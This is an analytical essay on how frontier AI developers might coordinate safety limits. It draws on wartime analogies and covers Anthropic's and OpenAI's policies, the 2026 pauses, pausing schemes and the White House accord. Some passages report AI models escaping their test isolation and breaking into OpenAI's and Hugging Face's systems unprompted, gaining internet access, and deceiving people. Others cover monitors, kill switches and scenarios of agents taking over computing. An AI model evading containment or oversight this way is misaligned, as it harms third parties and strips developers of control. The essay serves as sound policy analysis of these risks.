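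Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* describes how Schelling treated limited war as a bargaining process in which the two sides tacitly agreed on which weapons they could use and who could join the fighting. In the Korean War, for example, the fighting was ferocious, but neither side used nuclear weapons, and each largely spared important bases outside Korea that the other depended on. Each had a reason to keep to these limits as long as the other did, because both were capable of much greater violence.

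A shared limit also reduces the need to assume the worst about a rival. Suppose Northgate and a rival have the stag-hunt payoffs, so that Northgate should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Northgate initially puts that likelihood at 80 percent. It then hears a rumor that the rival has secretly begun a dangerous training run. Such a rumor is twice as likely to arise if the rival has begun one than if it hasn't, so Northgate's estimate falls to 67 percent. Two more independent rumors of the same kind lower it to 50 percent and then 33 percent, so Northgate races even if the rival has kept its word. A common rule can prevent this if it gives the rival an accepted way to disprove the rumors. Governments set up incident hotlines for a similar reason.

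Capability thresholds are unfortunately more like a rule that allows "some gas" than one that allows none. Whether a model gives a novice a "substantial chance" of making a weapon is a matter of degree, and two honest testers may disagree. A limit on computing power is much easier to recognize, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Developers may have to accept a cruder limit than their scientists would like, because a limit restrains a rival only if the rival can tell where it is.

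### Poison gas in the Second World War

Armies on both sides used gas heavily in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but not its manufacture, and Britain and France reserved the right to use it in retaliation. All the main European powers stockpiled gas during the Second World War, yet none used it on a large scale against another's army or cities. The restraint protected only those who could retaliate. Germany murdered millions of defenseless people in the same years, many of them with gas.

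In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling describes any understanding about gas as voluntary. Yet in May 1942 Winston Churchill threatened that Britain would use gas against military targets in Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. McMahan points out that gas is not obviously worse than artillery when armies use it only on the battlefield. He thinks armies obey the ban mainly because everyone senses that breaking it would leave them all worse off.

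The restraint on using gas in the Second World War supports the argument for shared limits, with some reservations. Gas was not very useful against troops with masks, and the wind could carry it back to the army that released it, so neither side gave up much by not using it. It also helped that Germany, which had developed nerve agents, wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. The restraint might not have survived a desperate moment, since Britain prepared to use gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded in 1940.

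Armies were more willing to use gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had accepted the ban, and Japan used it in China. Fear of retaliation seems to have restrained armies more than the text of the Protocol did, though the text gave both sides the same limit to watch.

### The bombing of cities in 1940

On September 1, 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring states not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their opponents did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month, but Britain and Germany largely spared each other's cities until the following spring.

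The restraint then broke down over a few months. On May 10, 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed the German town of Freiburg and killed 57 people, and their government blamed the Allies. Four days later German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam, and the next day Britain's war cabinet authorized raids on industry in the Ruhr. On the night of August 24 German crews bombed central London, probably by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night. Adolf Hitler publicly promised to wipe out British cities, and mass raids on London began on September 7.

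Both governments had said that they would attack only military targets, but people on the ground could not easily tell whether they did. Factories and railway yards stood among houses, and crews flying at night often missed by miles. In 1941 the British civil servant David Butt studied photographs from British raids and found that, of the crews who reported attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. A government whose city had been bombed could not tell whether the crews had missed their target or the enemy had changed its policy, and it had strong reasons to assume the worst.

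Mistakes were only part of the cause. After the fall of France, bombing was one of the few ways Britain could still attack Germany, and Germany had failed to defeat the Royal Air Force by attacking its airfields. A clearer line might only have delayed the collapse. Still, the sequence suggests that a shared rule for developers needs a procedure for accidents. If a rival's model is more dangerous than its tests indicated, Northgate should be able to find out whether the rival hid the result or made an honest mistake before deciding how to respond.

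### Where the comparison with developers fails

Benbaji's reasoning fits rivalry between countries better than rivalry between two companies in California. A company that may lose its customers by losing a race has a much weaker reason to impose a danger on others than a state that may lose its independence and many of its people in a war. In Benbaji's account, states settle for armies and equal rules because nobody can make them all disarm. Companies have governments above them, and a legislature can bind every developer in its territory.

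The people at risk have not agreed to anything either. Benbaji's argument depends on soldiers accepting the rules when they enlist, and his 2011 article leaves aside whether the same reasoning covers harm to civilians. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related objection to his book with Statman, about how an authoritarian ruler could sign away citizens' right to life when those citizens may follow the country's laws without endorsing them. A chief executive has even less standing to do this for the public. An agreement among five developers on a common threshold may lower the danger, but it does not make the remaining danger acceptable to everyone who bears it.

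Retaliation works differently among AI developers for the same reason. Britain's threat to use gas was aimed at the country that would have broken the rule. If a rival drops its safeguards and Northgate responds by dropping its own, much of the added danger falls on bystanders. Developers need penalties that fall on the violator, such as fines or the loss of access to computing power.

A developer's own model may also endanger it, particularly if the model evades human control. An army that uses poison gas runs a similar risk because the wind can blow the gas back, but the army can watch the weather, while a developer may not notice the danger until too late. A company that takes this risk seriously has a reason to stop even if its rivals continue, but the company whose agreement to a shared limit the others most need may be one that doesn't take the risk seriously and so sees less reason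 to stop.

Finally, developers are often unequal. Finlay (2022), in *Ethics, Force, and Power*, objects that Benbaji and Statman's theory requires a symmetrical distribution of power among states. The history of gas warfare gives this objection some support, since neither Ethiopia nor China could threaten to retaliate with gas. A developer with a long lead similarly has little to fear from a trailing rival's threat to race, so reciprocity alone may not restrain it.

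## The limits one developer sets for itself

A developer that has little to fear from its rivals may still limit its own work, and since 2023 several companies have published rules for when they would do so. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed some of their work without waiting for anyone else. Their rules differ in how much of the commitment still applies when a less careful company catches up.

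### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 applied to the models of the time, and Level 3 to models that could, for example, help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release until the required safeguards were in place. The policy left Level 4 and above largely undefined.

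Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that competitors would adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be coordinating the safeguards by the time they became too demanding for one company. The promise therefore rested on the assumption that Anthropic would not have to keep it by itself for long.

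The clearest success of Anthropic's limits was their effect on its staff. The company activated Level 3 in May 2025 without establishing that its models had crossed the threshold. To comply, it had developed filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and it considers the cost reasonable.

Anthropic also loosened parts of the policy. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. It also decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would automatically trigger only more testing, rather than stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated Level 3, it exempted attacks by sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that filters mattered more. These changes may all have been sensible,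 but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to them. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) also admits to small breaches of the policy, such as finishing one round of tests three days late.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

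Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It says its earlier promise did not depend on what rivals did, although the footnote discussed above had already made an exception.

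The developer gave other reasons too: the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organization RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged that it was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until such a standard was in place could have meant pausing for as long as governments declined to help.

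Anthropic's own commitments are similar to its recommendations for all developers when the danger is familiar, but very different when it is extreme. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to everyone. For models that could replace the few specialists able to design new weapons, it recommends protection that would hold against well-funded attackers, but promises only to extend protections at least as strong as Level 3 to more topics. Once AI can automate research, it recommends preventing any user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, from becoming much more able to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage is to do ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, and test more.

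Whether the change was justified depends on how rivals would have reacted to a pause. In the earlier three-company example, Northgate's private rule stopped helping only when its rivals' yearly risk rose from 5 percent to about 7 percent. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this kind. Its argument is also stronger for promises to pause than for promises to improve security, because a company can lose its lead during a long pause but can keep developing its next model while it improves protection against theft.

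Williams and Freund noted the temptation to find that a model falls just short of a threshold. Anthropic has less reason to do this without a required halt. But an honest finding that a model is dangerous also has less effect, since Anthropic can now publish it and carry on.

### When rivals change what Anthropic must do

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. The wording below follows version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026.

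| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed until it has one or no longer believes its lead is significant |
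| All close competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

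Suppose Northgate adopts these commitments and is about to finish a highly capable model. Two rivals are a month behind, one careful and the other with hardly any safeguards. Northgate is not clearly ahead, and its close rivals are not all careful, so the commitments in the table don't require it to delay. It would have to adopt a better safeguard from the careful rival if the cost were similar, but it could keep training in the meantime.

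This gap follows from Anthropic's reasoning, since it fears that a close and careless rival would take over if it paused. But it means that one careless company can release Northgate from the duty to delay, however careful the others are. If each close competitor has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that its model is safe, and these chances are independent, the chance that all of them can do so falls to 64 percent with two competitors and 41 percent with four. Northgate would also need strong evidence about each of them.

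The commitment that applies to a leading developer ends when the developer loses its lead. If Northgate is four months ahead and needs six months to show that its model is safe, the commitment will end before it has finished. The public still gets most of four months of safety work that it might not have had otherwise.

Anthropic describes these commitments as limited and expects that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it instead goes ahead partly because other companies' models are already dangerous, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. This requirement makes it harder for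 executives to use competition as a routine excuse, though neither body represents the people at risk.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework then describes when the company may do less.

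Under the clause, which OpenAI added in April 2025, the company may lower its requirements in one of these areas if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
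3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In the full framework, OpenAI also says it will share information to support its claim to be more protective. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against an AI race, saw the clause as a sign that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI had anticipated the charge, and says it will stay more protective than the less careful developer to avoid such a race.

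Both sides are partly right. If every developer followed the clause, the least careful one could not use it to weaken its safeguards further, because no other developer's would be weaker. But a developer that never adopted the clause can still drop its safeguards, and all the others may then weaken theirs almost as much.

The condition about overall risk limits how far they may follow, and it allows the most relaxation when a rival's safeguards are weakest. Suppose Northgate's filters block 95 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's block 40 percent. An attacker who tries each model once, with independent results, gets help from at least one of them 62 percent of the time. If Northgate lowers its own figure to 45 percent, still above the rival's, the attacker succeeds 82 percent of the time. That is a meaningful increase, so the clause should forbid the change. If the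 rival's filters block only 5 percent, the same cut raises the attacker's chance from about 95 to 98 percent, and Northgate could more easily argue that it makes no meaningful difference.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was still applying the existing version on September 1 and had published no replacement by early December, so the clause appears to remain in force. OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause, since it would have had to announce the adjustment.

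Other developers differ in how they take rivals into account. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. This resembles the split that Anthropic made a year later. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month as Google DeepMind's, a model reaches the highest threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that merely matches what a competitor has already released might never count. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said that its model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous questions it is supposed to refuse. That limit does not depend on what competitors do, but it is not necessarily strict.

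### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first paused after an accident during internal tests of cyberattack skills. Its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

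OpenAI was also finding that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By August 18 it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had also put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed, so a fixed budget buys roughly a sixth less training. OpenAI accepted this reduction without any promise that its competitors would do the same.

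The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for a Critical model and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would require. OpenAI has since released the model. The threshold helped cause a real interruption, but OpenAI itself decided that Astra had crossed it, wrote the missing standard and judged that it had met that standard.

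After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the structured evidence of safety that the company thinks developers should need before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI conceded that this evidence could not yet be as rigorous as it is in aviation or nuclear power.

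The pauses show that a company can stop expensive work at short notice without an agreement. They are weaker evidence on whether it would stop for long, or before anything had gone wrong. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the company's view that pausing training and evaluation hurt its competitive position and that a company holding back alone can lose ground.

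A private rule also depends on the staff who apply it. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders would have had no say in such a decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months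 apart. A company three months ahead would lose almost half its lead if the delay slowed everything it did. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime, so the real loss is probably smaller.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If it took five years, a six-week delay would be about 2 percent of the time needed. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei responds to this kind of proposal by arguing that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that careful developers can build it safely. The two disagree largely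 about how hard the safety problem is, which a six-week delay cannot settle.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it lets a new model help build the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. If a company produced a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12 percent of each cycle. Development would slow by less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

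Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, has proposed a much stricter limit, under which the leading developer would bar itself from using its best model for frontier research. This would weaken the feedback that drives recursive self-improvement, and the leader could adopt the limit without anyone's agreement. How much the limit would slow the leader depends on how much better its newest model is than the one before. Suppose Northgate's researchers work 1.5 times as fast with their best model and 1.4 times as fast with the previous one. Giving up the best model then reduces their speed by about 7 percent. If a breakthrough raises the first figure to 3, they lose more than half their speed. The limit would therefore slow the leader only slightly when progress is steady, but severely when self-improvement takes off, which is when the limit would matter most. Anthropic's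 argument for dropping its promise to pause applies here too, because rivals could keep using their own best models until one of them became the leader. Howard's limit would then bind that company only if it had also adopted it.

### Is a voluntary delay as good as a promise?

On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark signed, as did some people who want AI to develop faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures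 within a week.

Anthropic can answer that it is still able to pause, even though it no longer promises to. In April it clarified that its policy leaves it free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the November delay is an example. The delay also suggests that a company can act before an accident even when no published threshold requires it to.

The critics still have a strong reply, because a promise lets other people plan. In the stag hunt, a rival holds back only if it is confident enough that Northgate will too. If Northgate merely reserves the right to pause, the rival has to guess, and it may not learn of a pause until it has begun. A promise also helps employees object. Under the 2023 policy, an engineer who thought a model was too dangerous could point to a requirement that executives had already accepted. Now the engineer has to persuade them each time, except where one of the competitor-dependent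 commitments applies.

A promise that a developer can rewrite is a weak basis for anyone's plans. Anthropic kept the unconditional version of its promise for less than two and a half years and dropped it before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have become very burdensome.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the limits a company sets for itself do more good than they seem to, because they spread to other companies. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its competitors adopt it to keep up. His main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.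 Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

If he is right, Northgate's rivals would follow it part of the way, and the earlier arithmetic would favor its private rule. Some copying has clearly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track, so good ideas do not come only from the company that considers itself the most careful. Anthropic also says that some companies have adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own.

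Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, spread even faster. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in an essay in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. By November 16 OpenAI had begun a pilot with four outside organizations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Companies were also under pressure from governments. The White House accord of the same month advocated similar steps across the industry, and governments had earlier encouraged the spread of safety frameworks, most visibly at the Seoul summit. Copying is easier to explain when a company expects that it may soon have to take the same step anyway.

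Rivals were slower to adopt practices that could weaken their competitive position. OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the idea of a threshold but allowed themselves to do less if others did less, and Anthropic eventually gave up its own unconditional promise. Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would create agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but it concedes that they mostly did not. Anthropic's delay came soon after OpenAI's two pauses, but Amodei attributes it to a higher standard Anthropic set for itself. It is too early to know whether anyone will copy either company.

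One would expect this difference from Amodei's description of the mechanism. A practice that attracts good researchers may recoup its cost, so competitors have a commercial reason to adopt it. A pause might also attract some researchers, but it delays the product that funds their salaries. Companies concerned about their reputation will probably copy a competitor's filters, reports and outside evaluators much more readily than a year's delay.

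Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts that the hiring effect is real but doubts that it outweighs the harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that its idea of the "top" is still far too low. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem like a good fit, giving other companies a false impression of how much it matters. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that the leading company can pull others upward more strongly and that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that by Amodei's own account the race to the top also works from second place, and that Anthropic has a mixed record of making such sacrifices.

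Amodei's larger claim is that Anthropic's existence lowers the total risk. In the earlier example, three developers each had a yearly risk of 5 percent, for a total of 14.3 percent. If a careful fourth company joins them with a risk of 1 percent and changes nothing else, the total rises to 15.1 percent. To offset its own risk, the newcomer has to bring the other three down to about 4.7 percent each, a fairly modest improvement. But if the added competition pushes them up to 6 percent each, the total becomes 17.8 percent. Nobody knows which effect has been larger, because there is no industry without Anthropic to compare with.

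The leaders of both companies now want limits that apply to other developers as well. On November 30, the day Amodei's essay became public, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei's essay proposes a law that would control the pace of frontier AI development for every developer it covers.

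## Agreements among developers and governments

To keep a common limit, developers have to agree which test result stops work, which companies must then stop, and who can let them resume. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) covers these choices in much more detail than anything the leading companies signed in 2026.

### How a coordinated pause would work

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
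2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. The developers resume work once they have met a safety threshold.

Besides pausing training, developers would restrict access to similar models they had already released and withhold related research so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models. Alaga and Schuett suggest that restarting might require harder and more varied tests than the ones that triggered the pause. Otherwise, a developer could adjust a model just enough to pass the test it had failed.

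They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, who can claim penalties under a contract | The developers together |
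| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all developers hire | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator |

Suppose Northgate is training Osprey, a successor to Heron, and tests show that Osprey can break into a city's water controls without human help. A rival, Calder, is a month away from releasing a model of similar ability. Three other rivals are slightly behind.

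Under voluntary pausing, Northgate stops and publishes a summary of the result. Journalists and researchers press the other companies to stop, and two companies do. Calder replies that its own tests, which differ from Northgate's, found nothing alarming. The last rival says nothing. When Calder releases its model a month later, the two companies that stopped resume work, although Northgate still doesn't know why Osprey failed. Alaga and Schuett expect this pattern, since the other developers will probably want to resume before the one whose model caused the alarm. Northgate's executives may decide to test less thoroughly next time.

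With a mutual auditor, all five companies have already signed contracts with the same organization. The auditor runs the test on Osprey, which fails, and tells the other four companies. The contracts allow it to do this without asking Northgate. Calder objects that its model is only half the size of Osprey, so the two aren't similar. The auditor runs the same test on Calder's model, which also fails, and Calder has to postpone the release. Northgate finds the cause and retrains Osprey, and both companies wait until the auditor is satisfied.

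Calder could still break its contract and pay the penalty. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company gained 2 by racing while its rival held back, so the penalty would have to exceed 2 to deter a breach. If the auditor had a 50 percent chance of catching the company, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding pausing agreement. They prefer the mutual auditor as a compromise between what would protect the public and what companies might accept, though they concede that companies may not want to give one organization so much power over their revenue.

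False alarms are also more disruptive under a joint scheme, because one developer's failed test makes all of them pause. If five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing a harmless model, the chance of at least one mistaken pause in a year is about 33 percent. The chance that Northgate's own tests would cause one is about 8 percent, and under a private rule only Northgate would have to stop. This is a reason to set the common threshold high, as Alaga and Schuett recommend, but a high threshold makes it easier to miss a dangerous model.

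Several auditors would be less likely to miss a danger than one. If all five companies' models had the same hidden capability, and each of five auditors had an independent 60 percent chance of finding it, at least one would find it 99 percent of the time. A single auditor running the same test five times might miss it every time for the same reason. But several auditors could disagree about what counts as a failure. Alaga and Schuett also warn that lagging companies might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

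### A pause across several countries

A contract between five American companies would not bind a Chinese one. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described what a credible pause across the whole frontier would require. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

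Anthropic expects, but does not promise, that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that rivals can check on each other. But it adds that such arrangements took decades to build, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

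The trigger for a pause may be as hard to agree on as the inspections. Anthropic published a good deal of evidence that AI is taking over AI research. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems. In a test of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic did not say which of these measures should trigger a halt to work, or at what value. A rival could accept all the evidence and still argue that the time to pause was a year away.

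Critics doubted the proposal for different reasons. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic has since delayed its next model by six weeks, which is some evidence against his view, but such a delay is much easier than an open-ended pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex arms control process.

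The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a pause cannot work because, even if governments could reliably detect a violation, they would have no way to enforce the agreement on a sufficiently powerful state. It adds that a pause that did work would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

The point about enforcement is convincing if the powerful state would rather race whatever the others do. It is weaker if that state also fears losing control of its models, because the situation is then closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others do. Nobody could force the Soviet Union to keep an arms treaty either. The worry about surveillance remains even if every government is willing to cooperate, but it is less serious if inspectors would need to watch only a few data centers.

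### The petition and Amodei's plan

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition in July 2026, which is evidence that concern about the pace of AI development is common inside those companies. But the petition did not bind their employers, and many signers presumably kept working on the next model.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of one of those companies, proposed a plan for slowing down and gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the accident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of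 billions of dollars in damage.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. They check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

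Anthropic adopted the first step by itself. The second needs other companies, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The steps need not happen strictly in order, but the first makes the others easier, because a company is more likely to accept a limit if it can check whether its rivals are following it.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI might behave. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something useful to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. This gives the plan a rough target, but the three steps don't specify a capability level at which developers must slow down.

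The third step may conflict with Amodei's wish for the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions could preserve an American lead and so make it easier for American companies to slow down. But a Chinese developer has less reason to join a pause that would keep it behind its American competitors. China might ask for chips in return for its agreement, and American negotiators would then have to decide whether they valued the pause more than the export restrictions.

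In November, Amodei turned the domestic part of the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, so that recursive self-improvement never runs entirely by itself, and would pace frontier development. The first three principles would mostly give governments and the public better information, and only the last two would directly restrict development.

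A limit on the speed of AI development could be enforced without judging how dangerous a model is. For example, a law could make every developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one. Honest inspectors could disagree about whether a model can do a researcher's job, but they would probably agree about whether 60 days had passed. However, a fixed wait treats harmless and very dangerous models the same way. It would work best alongside a capability threshold, as a minimum delay that applies even when tests find no dangerous capabilities.

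### The White House accord

Leading American developers made a joint commitment on September 29, 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

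1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and after release, particularly for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

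The auditor in the third layer has a much narrower job than the mutual auditor it resembles. Each company chooses its own auditor, who assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", a phrase that the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the accord. The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so if Northgate plans to stop at a low level of danger and Calder at a very high one, both can pass their audits. Neither auditor has to warn the other company about a dangerous result, and neither can order a pause.

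One commitment in the accord comes closer to a common standard. According to the Free Press Journal, the companies promised to keep every model from breaking into computer systems or using them in ways that nobody intended. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their tests. Rivals could often agree that a break-in had happened because it is fairly conspicuous, a little like the use of gas in Schelling's example. But the commitment covers what a model has done, whereas a capability threshold is meant to take effect before the harm. The accord also sets no consequence for a break-in beyond the general duty to fix problems.

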